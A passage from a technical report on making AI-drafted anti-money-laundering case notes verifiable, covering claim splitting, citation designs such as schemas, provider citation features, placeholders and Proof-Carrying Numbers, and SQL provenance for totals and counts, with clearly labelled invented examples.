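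Splitting a note well does not always make checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that dividing claims did not consistently improve accuracy and multiplied the cost by two to four. Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims whole scored higher than their own method on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, by 86.2 to 85.9 with one model and 87.6 to 83.5 with another. Their checker was often too strict because one rejected part made the whole claim fail. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence, but can have no effect or make checking worse when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts on the parts are unreliable.

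A case note can meet the condition about evidence because the store holds separate items, so each claim can have its own item of evidence. Splitting also shows a human reviewer which fact lacks a source, whether or not it improves the machine's accuracy. The software should still keep the original sentence beside its claims and test the evidence against both. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a similar repair, which rescores the retrieved passages against the full claim to restore the context that splitting removed.

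### Claims of absence

For claim (6), a search record takes the place of a source passage. It could contain the following:

| Field | Invented value | What the agent could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Names and spellings | "Company A LLC", "Company A", and the former name "Acorn Trading" | A report that misspells the name |
| Sources | A news archive and a web search engine | A local newspaper that neither covers |
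| Dates | Search on 14 April 2026; articles since 1 January 2016 | A story from 2014 |
| Filters | English; must contain "fraud", "laundering" or "convicted" | A report in Spanish, or one that uses "indicted" |
| Results | Both searches completed; nine articles, all opened | Later pages of results, if the agent had read only the first |
| Dismissed hits | Seven about another company with the same name; two that name A as the victim of a fraud | A report that did concern A |

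The record has to state that the searches completed, because a search that times out can look the same as one that finds nothing. The dismissed hits matter most in this example, because the searches returned nine articles and "no adverse media was found" became true only after the agent had rejected all of them. Each rejection is a claim that needs its own reason and a link to the article. Seven of the rejections are negative identity claims, which assert that the article is about a different company with the same name as Company A.

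The sentence in the note should claim no more than the record shows. For example, it could say, "On 14 April 2026, searches of two sources under three names returned nine articles, none of which reported wrongdoing by Company A." Ordinary software can fill in all of this from the record except the judgment that none of the articles reported wrongdoing, so the model cannot describe a narrow search as a thorough one.

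How much an empty result proves depends on the source. If a search of a full sanctions list under the right name finds nothing, that name is not on the list that day. An empty news search proves less because there is no complete list of news to search. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. Most bank customers are less well known than people with Wikipedia pages, so finding no news about them is even weaker evidence.

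Checking an absence also takes more reading. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that seven were discovered only by reading an entire page, often because the page omitted something it should have included. Highlighting a passage does not help with this kind of claim.

Other claims of absence are easier to overlook. "This was A's first wire to B" means there were no earlier ones, so checking it requires a search of A's whole payment history. The evidence for "A gave no explanation for the deposits" must include the bank's request to A and a record that no answer had arrived by a certain date. If nobody asked, the sentence is true but makes A look evasive. The splitter should treat words such as "first", "only", "never" and "no" as signs of an absence claim.

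### Judgements

A judgement such as (7) can cite the facts it compares and the policy that makes the comparison matter. Suppose A's customer file describes a software company expecting at most $5,000 a month in cash, and the bank's policy treats anything above three times the declared amount as inconsistent. The limit is then $15,000, and a reviewer can confirm by arithmetic that A's deposits of $131,600 exceed it.

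The policy supplies what argumentation theory calls a warrant, the reason a fact supports a conclusion. *The Warrant Gap* uses the term to distinguish evidence that justifies a claim from evidence that merely accompanies it. For example, an agent could attach A's certificate of incorporation to (7). The document would be genuine and about the right company, but it would give no reason to believe the judgement.

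Even with the right citations, (7) may be wrong. A may have sold its old equipment for cash, or its customer file may be five years out of date. The note should therefore explain how the facts lead to the conclusion, because a reviewer can dispute a reason more easily than a bare conclusion. For example, it could say: "The deposits are almost nine times the policy limit for A's declared cash income, and the file contains no explanation." The second half of that sentence says that something is missing, so checking it requires a search of the file. If the bank has no written policy, the agent should give its own reason.

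Systems that sort statements by type do not always require supporting evidence for judgements. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains research agents with two kinds of scoring criteria. Factual criteria come with supporting documents, but logical criteria, which assess comparison and reasoning, do not. That works for scoring essays, but in a case note the same rule would leave the most contestable sentence, (7), without any links. Linking (7) in the same way as (2) would make a judgement look as certain as a payment. The screen could label the links under (7) "based on" and those under (2) "source".

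A sentence that looks factual can also contain a judgement. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss sentences whose final phrase may be either a reported fact or the writer's interpretation. For example, a case note might say, "Company A made 14 deposits below $10,000, avoiding the reporting rule." The deposit rows support everything before the comma. The last four words are an accusation of evasion, so the splitter should list them as a separate judgement with its own evidence.

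## Attaching citations to claims

Splitting the note into claims does not link claim (2a), the $118,000 wire, to E-007, the payment record. Developers create these links in five main ways. They differ in whether the model chooses its evidence before, during or after writing, and in whether the model or ordinary software puts the figures into the sentence. Each way prevents some errors but not others.

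### Identifiers in a fixed format

The simplest design gives the model every evidence item with its identifier and asks for a list of claims in return. For (2a), the model might return this:

```
{
  "claim": "On 30 March 2026 Company A wired $118,000 to Company B.",
  "type": "record",
  "evidence": ["E-007"]
}
```

A model that is only told which format to use may break it or leave out the evidence field. Providers therefore offer constrained decoding, in which software lets the model write only what fits a given template, called a schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, this guarantees well-formed output with the correct field types and no required fields missing. The guarantee covers only form, so a text field would accept "E-700" in place of "E-007" even if the case has no item E-700.

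The developer can look up each identifier and reject any that the case doesn't contain, which brings citation validity to 100 percent. The model can still miswrite E-007 as E-006, which identifies another real payment. A check digit in the identifier, like those in bank account numbers, would catch most such slips, but not a wrong choice of evidence.

A required citation field also forces the model to enter something when a claim has no evidence. The schema should accept an empty list, and the note should then show the claim as unsupported.

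This design needs only a single pass, so it takes little compute, but it relies on the model to cite everything it should. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o answer questions and cite source numbers in brackets as it wrote, without a schema. GPT-4o left 25.8 percent of sentences uncited on one set of questions and 40 percent on another. A schema with an evidence field for every claim would at least make such gaps visible.

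### Citations from the provider's interface

Some providers build citation into the interface through which developers use the model. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such feature. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on, and Anthropic's software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude then returns its answer in pieces, each of which can carry a list of citations. A citation to plain text gives a range of characters, and one to a PDF gives a range of pages. The developer can also divide the content into blocks, which suits transactions because each row can have its own block. Claim (2a) would then look like this:

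```
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "On 30 March 2026 Company A wired $118,000 to Company B.",
  "citations": [{
    "type": "content_block_location",
    "cited_text": "2026-03-30 | wire out | 118000.00 USD | to Company B",
    "document_index": 0,
    "start_block_index": 6,
    "end_block_index": 7
  }]
}
```

Numbering starts at zero and the range stops before the end number, so this citation covers only the seventh block. If the developer supplied the evidence items in order, that block is E-007. The interface has no record of the bank's identifiers, so the bank's software has to track which block matches which identifier.

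The model produces only the location, and Anthropic's software extracts the quoted text from there. Simon Willison, a software developer, compares this to "Deterministic Quoting", a technique by Matt Yeung in which code copies quotations so that the model cannot alter them. The quotation above will therefore match the supplied row exactly. But the model still writes the claim, and could put $181,000 beside a correct quotation of $118,000.

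The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". According to a set of code examples from Anthropic, the feature also won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not supply. By November 2026, the documentation no longer included the sentence with the guarantee, but it still described the same mechanism. Both editions describe the cited passages as supporting the claims, but neither guarantees that they do.

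The November edition explains how to extract a list of fields from a document with a citation for each. For coverage, it says developers should check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because "The API doesn't guarantee either." A bank that uses the feature can therefore expect high citation validity, but has to measure evidence support and coverage itself.

The feature cannot cite images, so it cannot cite a scanned invoice without extractable text until the bank runs its own text extraction. FIS says that its agent, which runs on Claude, links statements to images of checks, so FIS presumably adds those links itself. The model can also read, but not cite, the title and background information that a developer attaches to each document. If the retrieval time of the Companies House entry is in the background field, the model can write "on 14 April 2026" in claim (4) but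 cannot cite a source for the date.

The feature also conflicts with fixed schemas. In May, Anthropic warned that its interface rejects requests that combine the two, because citations have to appear between pieces of text and a strict schema leaves no room for them. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives the same warning for the Anthropic models it hosts. The November documentation suggests asking for one line per field and converting the lines into structured data afterwards. It also lists the feature as unavailable in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, so a bank building on that service needs another design.

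### Choosing the evidence before writing

A model that writes first and cites as it goes can produce a sentence for which it has no source. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order. The model first copies out the passages it will need, word for word. Software looks for each passage in the source documents and drops any it can't find, so an invented quotation goes no further. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write. Finally, it writes one sentence at a time, aiming for the most probable sentence given what it has written so far and the current group:

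```
p(next sentence | earlier sentences, current group of passages)
```

The group then becomes the sentence's citation. The price is a series of model calls instead of one.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with inline citing, where the model adds source numbers as it writes, using Google's Gemini for both. For question answering, an automatic checker found support for 78.7 percent of sentences written with their method and 49.8 percent of those written with inline citing. For summaries of several news articles, inline citing did better, with 88.7 percent supported against 79.5 percent. Inline citing had an advantage because it cited whole documents, which give a checker more text in which to find support. The cited text behind each answer sentence averaged 2,153 tokens (words or parts of words) with inline citing and 65 with their method. They report that the shorter citations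 cut the effort of human fact-checking by more than half.

Selecting evidence first doesn't guarantee that it will support the sentence the model writes. When Slobodkin and colleagues trained a much smaller model to do the same steps, the checker found support for only 45 to 64 percent of its sentences. In case notes, the model may also carry "director of Company B" from an earlier sentence into the one about the fraud conviction, because it sees the earlier sentences as well as the selected passages. This would create the same unchecked identity link that careless splitting can.

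Wan and colleagues make the plan stricter by having the model write a short program before any text. The program names the source sentences and the operation to perform on them, such as paraphrasing one sentence or fusing two. For sentence (2) of the invented note, it could look like this:

```
fusion(E-007, E-013)
```

Here E-013 is Company B's registry entry, which gives its London address. Software runs the program, a model carries out each operation, and the inputs automatically become the citations. Every sentence therefore has at least one citation, so coverage is 100 percent, but the cited evidence may not support the sentence.

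Wan and colleagues measured support with a score that rises when the cited text fully backs each statement and falls when a citation contributes nothing. With GPT-4o and citations to single sentences, the score rose from 54.2 with inline citing to 79.4 on one set of questions, and from 54.0 to 82.8 on the other. The answers got somewhat worse. On the first set, the score for including the expected facts fell from 42.3 to 41.0. On the second, overlap with the wording of the reference answers fell from 39.9 to 32.3, although the decline was smaller in human ratings and on stronger automatic measures.

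The program also shows where an error arose. A checker can compare each operation's output with its inputs and repeat only the operations that fail, which were 4.5 percent of the operations in one set of questions. An analyst could likewise fix one faulty sentence of a note without having the agent rewrite the rest. Wan and colleagues exclude tasks that need complex reasoning or several steps of inference, so their method would not cover a judgement such as claim (7).

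### Writing first and finding sources afterwards

In the opposite approach, the model writes the whole text and a second process finds sources for it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, which searches for evidence for finished text and edits whatever it cannot support, while keeping as much of the original as it can. This works with text from any model and could also work with a sentence that an analyst types into the note, but it requires a second round of processing.

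This method is weak because the search starts from a finished sentence and looks for text that resembles it. Suppose the agent wrote that B's director has a conviction for VAT fraud, without having read that anywhere. A search for "John Smith VAT fraud" would find the 2019 newspaper report about the plumber in Leeds, and that real article would then be cited for an invented accusation. The same search might well miss the later article about the quashed conviction, because its wording is less similar to the sentence.

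Wan and colleagues distinguish corroborative sources, which agree with a statement, from contributive ones, which led the model to write it. Searching for sources after the text is written generally finds corroborative ones. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes methods that look for contributive sources afterwards by analysing signals inside the model, such as which parts of the input it attended to. A bank that rents a commercial model usually has no access to those signals.

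Finding the exact source after an answer is written is also hard. Wan and colleagues tested how well several methods could find the source sentences that people had marked as relevant to each answer. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and accounted for both misses and false alarms. Prompting a language model scored 7.8, and searching for similar wording scored 0.1. A program-based method, which tried to reconstruct how the answer could have come from the sources, scored 47.4.

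Figures are easy to link to the wrong source because the same number can occur in many places. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) linked figures in AI-written basketball reports to the game's statistics by searching the text for every value in those statistics. Only 35 to 46 percent of the links were right, depending on the model that wrote the report. A bank would have the same problem with a round sum such as $5,000, which may occur dozens of times in one account.

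Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, nevertheless recommend citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes work. They tested both approaches on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Since an agent investigating an alert always retrieves evidence, their most relevant results are for the two versions that used a standard retrieval step:

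| Dataset | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions, short sources) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (questions, long sources) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the answer, not the share of claims that carry a citation. Correctness combines coverage with the share of the answer's citations that are right. Citing after writing the answer had higher coverage on all four datasets but lower correctness on three. In a case note, one right payment record is enough for (2a), and adding a wrong one could mislead the reviewer, so the loss in correctness probably matters more than the gain in coverage.

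Two expert annotators also rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. On average, they found every claim supported in 78 percent of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69 percent with citations written during generation. They found invented citations, or citations to sources outside the reference collection, in 37 and 41 percent respectively. A bank would catch most of those by looking up the identifiers. The averages also include methods without retrieval, some of which gave odd results. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards without retrieval scored 88 percent for correctness, far above any method with retrieval, although Saxena and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main driver of quality. Their results are therefore weak grounds for choosing a design for case notes.

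If a bank adds citations afterwards, it can limit the search to items the agent had in its input when it wrote the sentence. It should also search for evidence against the claim, and accept that the search may find nothing.

### Placeholders that software fills

In every design so far, the model writes the figures itself. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a data field wherever a value should go. For (2a), it would write:

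```
On {{ E007.date }} {{ E007.sender }} wired {{ E007.amount }}
to {{ E007.recipient }}.
```

(The hyphen in E-007 must be removed because Jinja, the templating language that SymGen imitates, would parse it as a minus sign.) Ordinary software then replaces each placeholder with the value from the record and links it to that field. The model cannot turn $118,000 into $181,000, because it never writes the digits. The reviewer gets a separate link for the date, the amount and each name.

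The model can still choose the wrong field, such as the wire's booking date instead of its order date. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked for this on 20 basketball games, each with hundreds of data fields. Three of them judged 99.8 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5 percent of GPT-4's to be correct. Sometimes the model named a field that did not exist or made a syntax error, so the software could not fill the placeholder. In the main writing tests, up to 4 percent of texts had at least one unfilled placeholder. A bank's software can detect an unfilled placeholder and stop the note, whereas a mistyped amount would look normal.

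The words around the placeholders have no such protection and can be wrong, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. The model could write "received" instead of "wired", or leave out that the bank later reversed the payment, and the correct figures would still make the sentence look reliable.

Placeholders can also make reasoning harder. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94 percent of the time in ordinary text and 66 percent with placeholders. It had trouble, for example, finding the largest of several values, probably because it had written their field names instead of the numbers. GPT-4 fell only from 94 to 88 percent, and current models may lose less still. Having GPT-4 write ordinary text first and then convert it to use placeholders raised its score to 91 percent, but roughly doubled the text it had to produce.

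Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether the links helped readers. They recruited 60 people online and asked each to compare four basketball reports with a table of statistics. Two of the reports had links, so that pointing at a number showed which statistic it came from. Each report had a 50 percent chance of containing an error, which the researchers made by replacing a reference to one statistic with a reference to another whose value was within two units of the original. They timed how long readers took to decide whether each report matched the table, and paid a bonus for correct answers.

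Readers took 1.98 minutes on average with links and 2.50 without, a saving of about 20 percent. They were no better at finding the errors, but they felt more confident, rating their certainty at 4.63 out of 5 instead of 4.44. This combination is worrying for a bank because readers could have used the links to find the errors. Pointing at the altered number showed that it came from the wrong statistic. The readers were not financial investigators, and a basketball report is simpler than a case note, but the study is a reason not to assume that visible links make reviewers more accurate.

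### A system that drafts SAR narratives

Published work on financial crime has paid less attention to citations. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a multi-agent system that drafts SAR narratives. They built it after trying models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 on raw case data. The models handled simple cases reasonably well, but in complex ones they invented transactions and customer contacts, even with instructions not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

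Co-Investigator AI first converts the alert data into structured summaries and masks sensitive details. Conventional machine-learning models estimate which types of crime the case may involve, and a planning agent uses these estimates to decide which specialised agents to start, such as those that look for unusual locations or payment volumes. Another agent searches news and sanctions sources. A writing agent combines the findings into a draft, and the software restores the masked details. A validation agent then compares the amounts, dates, jurisdictions and identities in the draft with the original data and flags differences. Finally, an investigator edits the text.

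The validation step could catch a wrong amount, but Naik and colleagues do not report how often it does. They also do not describe attaching record identifiers to the draft's sentences, so an investigator who doubts a figure apparently has to find the record unaided. The masking is similar to SymGen's method because software restores details that the model never saw. A bank with such a system could extend the masking to amounts and dates and keep a link to each field.

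Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the system's drafts from 1 to 5. Narrative completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency gains 3.06. Naik and colleagues divided these scores by five to get percentages, and their conclusion describes the efficiency score as a time saving of around 61 percent. That figure is a converted opinion score, on a scale where the lowest possible rating would count as 20 percent, and the paper reports no timed comparison. A separate automatic evaluation compared drafts with narratives by human investigators. Neither evaluation measured citation validity, evidence support or citation coverage, although an experiment on triaging money-laundering alerts has shown that citations can be measured in this field.

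### Matching the design to the claim

Placeholders work well for claims that repeat values from a record, such as the wire in (2a), the London address in (2b), the directorship in (4) and the search details in (6). Placeholders for computed claims, such as the deposit total, have to point to a stored calculation instead of a single row. Proof-Carrying Numbers, a related scheme, has software check each figure against its data before marking it as verified.

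Claim (5a) reports what a newspaper printed, so it depends on exact wording in ordinary prose. For this claim, the agent should select the passage first or use the provider's citation feature, so that the reviewer sees the newspaper's sentence beside the claim.

For an identity link such as (5b), a fixed schema can require one item for the director, another for the convicted man, and the matching detail. For the judgement in (7), the schema can have separate fields for the facts, the bank's policy and the reasoning. The model may fill these fields badly, but a missing policy will be obvious. If the bank uses Anthropic's citation feature for news articles and a strict schema for these claims, the agent should make a separate request for each.

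Searching for sources afterwards is most useful for sentences that an analyst adds by hand, because the agent had no chance to cite evidence for them. The software should mark any source it finds as a suggestion and ask the analyst to confirm it, since the analyst knows which record the sentence came from.

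## Tracing totals, counts and ratios to queries and transactions

Claims (1a) to (1c) of the invented note describe Company A's cash deposits in March, and claim (3) compares those deposits with the wire to Company B. All four are computed claims, so a reviewer needs the calculation as well as the rows to verify them.

### One filter, two totals

Suppose the agent ran this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

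```
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(amount), MAX(amount)
FROM transactions
WHERE account = 'A-4471'
  AND type = 'cash deposit'
  AND deposited_on >= '2026-03-01'
  AND deposited_on <  '2026-04-01'
```

It returns 15 deposits totalling $140,800. The bank later reversed one of them, a deposit of $9,200. One more line leaves it out:

```
  AND status <> 'reversed'
```

The two queries lead to different notes:

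| | Without the status line | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits | 15 | 14 |
| Total | $140,800 | $131,600 |
| $118,000 wire as a share of the cash | 83.8% | 89.7% |

Both notes would cite real rows from the right account that add up to the stated total, so citation validity would be 100 percent for both. The notes differ only in the filter, which does not appear in any of the rows.

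The right total depends on why the bank reversed the deposit. If a teller entered the same cash twice, A made 14 deposits. But if A handed over $9,200 and asked for it back when the teller wanted identification, the fifteenth deposit may be the most suspicious, and the filter hides it. The note should therefore mention the exclusion: "14 cash deposits totalling $131,600, excluding one of $9,200 that the bank reversed."

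The added line also removes ordinary deposits if the database leaves their status empty, because SQL treats a comparison with an empty value as neither true nor false and keeps only rows where the comparison is true. Some systems leave the original row unchanged and record the reversal as a second row of minus $9,200. If that row also has the type "cash deposit", the first query gives the right total, $131,600, with a count of 16.

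An agent that ran both queries might mix their results and write that A made 14 deposits totalling $140,800, each below $10,000. That is impossible, since 14 amounts below $10,000 add up to less than $140,000. Software can test for such contradictions, but it is simpler to take the count, the total and the maximum from a single query.

### What to store with a calculation

The evidence item for a computed claim needs five parts:

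| Part | Invented value | What a reviewer could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The text above, with the status line | The exclusion of reversed deposits |
| Parameters | Account A-4471; 1 to 31 March 2026 | A second account that the agent didn't search |
| Data version | The warehouse after the load of 14 April 2026 | A correction that arrived later |
| Result | 14; $131,600; highest deposit $9,900 | A figure that the model miscopied |
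| Contributing rows | The identifiers of 14 deposits | A deposit that doesn't belong in the total |

Recording the data version helps reviewers avoid mistaking later data changes for agent errors. For example, if a query on 14 April correctly returned 15 deposits and the bank reversed the $9,200 deposit on 20 April, the same query in May would return 14. A reviewer who didn't know the data version would conclude that the agent had miscounted.

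To get the contributing rows, the software runs a second query that uses the same conditions but lists the row identifiers instead of adding up the amounts. Both queries should read the same snapshot of the database, or a deposit that arrives between them will appear in only one. Listing the rows that the status line removed is also useful. Here there is only one, and a reviewer who sees it can ask why the bank reversed it.

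For the ratio in claim (3), the item holds the formula, the unrounded result (0.8967), and links to claims (2a) and (1b). If someone corrects the total, the software can find every ratio that depends on it.

### How databases trace a result to its rows

Database researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name provenance. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance from where-provenance, which is the location in the source data from which a query extracted a value. For the wire in (2a), that location is the amount column of one payment row. The total of $131,600 has no such location, because the query computed it instead of copying it.

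Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the existence of a result. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain it through witnesses, which are sets of rows sufficient to produce the result. In their example, a query looks for travel agencies that offer boat tours. One agency offers two, so its row and either tour row are enough to put it on the list. Similarly, any one of A's deposits is enough to show that A deposited cash in March. A total depends on all the deposits, because removing any one of them changes it.

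Two queries that always return the same answer can still have different provenance. Cheney and colleagues show this by adding an unnecessary join (an operation that combines rows from two tables) to a simple query, which lengthens the list of witnesses without changing the answer. A list of rows therefore cannot replace the text of the query, and an auditor who compares two investigations of A may find different lists for the same figure.

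Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed a way to record how the rows combine as well as which ones contributed. Each row gets a variable. The database multiplies variables when it uses rows together and adds them when there are alternative ways to reach the same result. The outcome is a polynomial of the kind taught at school. In one of their examples, two results both depend on rows r and s, but their polynomials differ:

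```
first result:    2r² + rs
second result:   2s² + rs
```

If row s turns out to be false, setting s to 0 leaves 2r² for the first result and 0 for the second, so only the first result remains. A plain list of contributing rows would not show this difference, because it is the same for both results. Replacing each variable with the number of copies of its row gives the number of copies of the result. With five copies of r and one of s, the first result appears 2 × 25 + 5 = 55 times.

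This arithmetic needs only a semiring, which has addition, multiplication, a zero and a one that obey the usual laws, but need not have subtraction. A bank could therefore use the same polynomial for several purposes, putting in numbers to count copies or security levels to work out who may see a result.

Sums need an extension, which Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) introduced in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*. They prove that labels on whole rows cannot handle totals under the original scheme while still giving the usual results. One could store a separate total for every combination of rows that somebody might delete, but fifteen deposits have 32,768 combinations. Their solution is to attach variables to the values inside the sum. Their example adds the salaries of three employees in a department, which are 20, 10 and 15:

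```
p1 ⊗ 20  +  p2 ⊗ 10  +  p3 ⊗ 15
```

The symbol ⊗ pairs a row's variable with its value without multiplying them yet. If every row is present once, each variable is 1 and the total is 45. If someone deletes the third row, p3 becomes 0 and the total is 30. If the table holds two copies of the first row, three of the second and one of the third, the total is 40 + 30 + 15 = 85.

Company A's deposits work the same way:

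```
d1 ⊗ 9,500  +  d2 ⊗ 9,300  +  ...  +  d15 ⊗ 9,200
```

The total is $140,800 when d15 is 1 and $131,600 when d15 is 0. A single stored expression gives the total in both versions of the note and shows which deposit accounts for the difference.

Many monitoring rules add up or count transactions and then compare the result with a limit. In SQL, this comparison is a HAVING condition. Its truth depends on which rows are present, so Amsterdamer and colleagues keep it as a symbol until the variables representing the rows have values. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) defines the meaning of such conditions without these symbols by adding a limited form of subtraction to the algebra. With such provenance, a bank could work out whether an alert would still have occurred without a deposit that was later reversed.

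ProvSQL tracks provenance in PostgreSQL. Its documentation page *where provenance* says that where-provenance is off by default because it slows every query. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the query itself, so it doesn't depend on one database product. For a count or sum from a single table, a bank probably needs neither, since the second query already lists the rows. Provenance polynomials become more useful when a query joins several tables or builds on the results of other queries.

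Provenance describes only the rows the query used. It would not show that Company A had also deposited cash into a second account, because the query did not read that account.

### Dates, duplicates, currencies and joins

How a query handles dates can change which deposits a total includes. If the date column also stores the time of day, the condition "between 2026-03-01 and 2026-03-31" typically stops at midnight at the start of 31 March and omits the rest of that day. If the database stores times in UTC, a deposit made at 8:30 p.m. in New York on 31 March has a timestamp of 1 April. Cash that A deposited on Saturday 28 February and the bank booked on Monday 2 March belongs to February by deposit date and to March by booking date.

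Duplicates usually come from a loading program that ran twice. Removing rows with the same date and amount is risky, because a customer who splits a large sum may well make two real deposits of $9,400 on the same day. The query should instead keep one row for each payment reference from the core banking system.

The exchange rate can affect whether a claim about a single deposit is true, as well as changing the total. Suppose one of A's deposits was €9,000. At an invented rate of $1.08 per euro, it is worth $9,720. At an invented rate of $1.12, it is worth $10,080, which makes claim (1c), that each deposit was below $10,000, false. The evidence item should therefore include the rate, its source and its date.

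Joins can multiply rows. Suppose the agent joins the deposits to a table of people authorised to use the account, because it wants their names, and A has two. Each deposit now appears twice, and the query returns 28 deposits totalling $263,200. In Green and colleagues' notation, a deposit d joined to signatories s1 and s2 becomes:

```
d · (s1 + s2)  =  d·s1 + d·s2
```

Setting every variable to 1 gives 2, the number of times the deposit is counted. An agent that notices the inflated count may ask for the number of distinct deposits. That corrects the count to 14 but leaves the total at $263,200, so the wire appears to be 45 percent of the cash instead of 90 percent.

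Missing values cause a less visible error. SQL's SUM skips a NULL amount, but COUNT(*) still counts the row. If one of 14 deposit amounts failed to import, the query would count 14 deposits but total only 13 of them.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether models could find faults in data systems, and the faults they planted included several of these errors. The best of the seven commercial models named the right cause in 69 percent of runs and the weakest in 20 percent. Stronger models were better at finding duplicates, wrong joins and shifted date boundaries, but empty values and renamed columns were hard for all of them. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software run fixed tests on each calculation, such as comparing row counts before and after a join.

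### When the model does the arithmetic

Sometimes the agent has no database to query. If another bank sends a customer's account statement as a PDF, the model may read the figures and add them up itself, which leaves no query to store.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) defines the verifiable provenance of such an answer as a part of the text from which the same model gives an equivalent answer. Asking models to name the sentences behind their answers was unreliable. The named sentences reproduced the answer in 74 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 65 percent for GPT-4o mini and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. These models are old now, but testing whether the named text reproduces the answer is still useful because it doesn't rely on the model's account of its own work.

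The BLIP system searches for the evidence by experiment. It first narrows the text to the parts that seem most relevant and still reproduce the answer. It then removes sentences and reruns the question until removing any further sentence would change the answer. Removing one sentence at a time from the full text took more than two hours per question on one dataset and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP's shortcuts reduce the cost to about that of the original question.

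This approach suits counts and sums of positive numbers, but works badly for averages. In Lin and colleagues' example, the numbers 1 to 5 average 3, so the number 3 alone reproduces the answer and counts as sufficient evidence. Company A's fourteen deposits average exactly $9,400, so a single deposit of $9,400 would pass the same test. Also, if the model's answer is wrong, the method finds evidence that leads the model to the same wrong answer.

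A bank can avoid most of this by having the model copy each amount from the statement, along with its page and position, and using ordinary code to add up the amounts. The code and the list of amounts then serve the same purpose as a stored query and its rows.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Even when the stored result is right, the model may miscopy it into the note. Placeholders prevent this by having software insert the figure. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a scheme Solatorio (2025) developed at the World Bank, the model writes the figure and software checks it before display. The figures can come from any structured source, such as a statistical database or a financial data service.

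The scheme starts from a list of trusted values. Solatorio also uses the word "claim" for these, although each one is a stored fact and not a statement in a note. A claim tuple has seven parts, shown here with invented values for Company A's total:

```
⟨ identifier, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata ⟩
⟨ "c-1b", cash deposits, Company A, March 2026,
  131600, USD, "calculation E-021" ⟩
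```

The model has to wrap each number in a tag, or token, that names a tuple:

```
Company A deposited $<claim id="c-1b">131,600</claim> in cash.
```

The display software looks up the tuple and compares the two numbers under the matching rules that the developer has allowed. If v is the number in the text and v* the stored value, there are four possible rules:

| Rule | The software accepts v if | Example |
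|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v* | "131,600" |
| Rounding | v and v* round to the same number at a chosen precision | "90" for 89.67 |
| Alias | v times an approved unit of scale equals v* | "131.6 thousand" |
| Tolerance | v lies within a set margin of v*, and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 130,000", with a margin of 2 percent |

The exact rule can flag a correctly rounded figure. In Solatorio's sample run, the data source gave economic growth in the Philippines as 5.69201612823412 percent, the model wrote 5.69, and the software showed a warning under that rule. The rounding rule can pass an incorrect figure because it rounds both numbers. At whole-number precision, it would accept "90.4 percent" against a stored 89.67, since both round to 90. A bank should round only the stored value and require the text to match the result.

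Solatorio proves several guarantees for the scheme. The software marks a number as verified if and only if it is properly tagged and matches a tuple under an allowed rule. A number with no tag, an unknown identifier or the wrong value stays unverified. Stricter rules can remove marks but never add any. The model also can't produce a mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display software ignores such text and works out the mark itself.

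These guarantees don't cover the query or the words around the number. If the agent used the query without the status line, the tuple holds $140,800, and the software will mark "$140,800" as verified. The tuple names Company A, but the four rules compare only numbers, so the software would also mark the sentence "Company B deposited $131,600 in cash" as verified.

The scheme also doesn't cover ratios, since Solatorio leaves values derived from several tuples to future work. The software would have to divide $118,000 by $131,600 itself before it could check claim (3). Another limitation is that the scheme depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest models do this reasonably often, but gives no rates.

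### OpenAI's worked example

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (23 July 2026), a notebook of explanations and runnable code, applies recalculation to a money-laundering case. The customer, an invented wholesaler called Northstar Imports, deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash on one day and wires $28,200 to a supplier in Britain later that day. The deposits total $28,500, so the wire is 98.9 percent of the cash.

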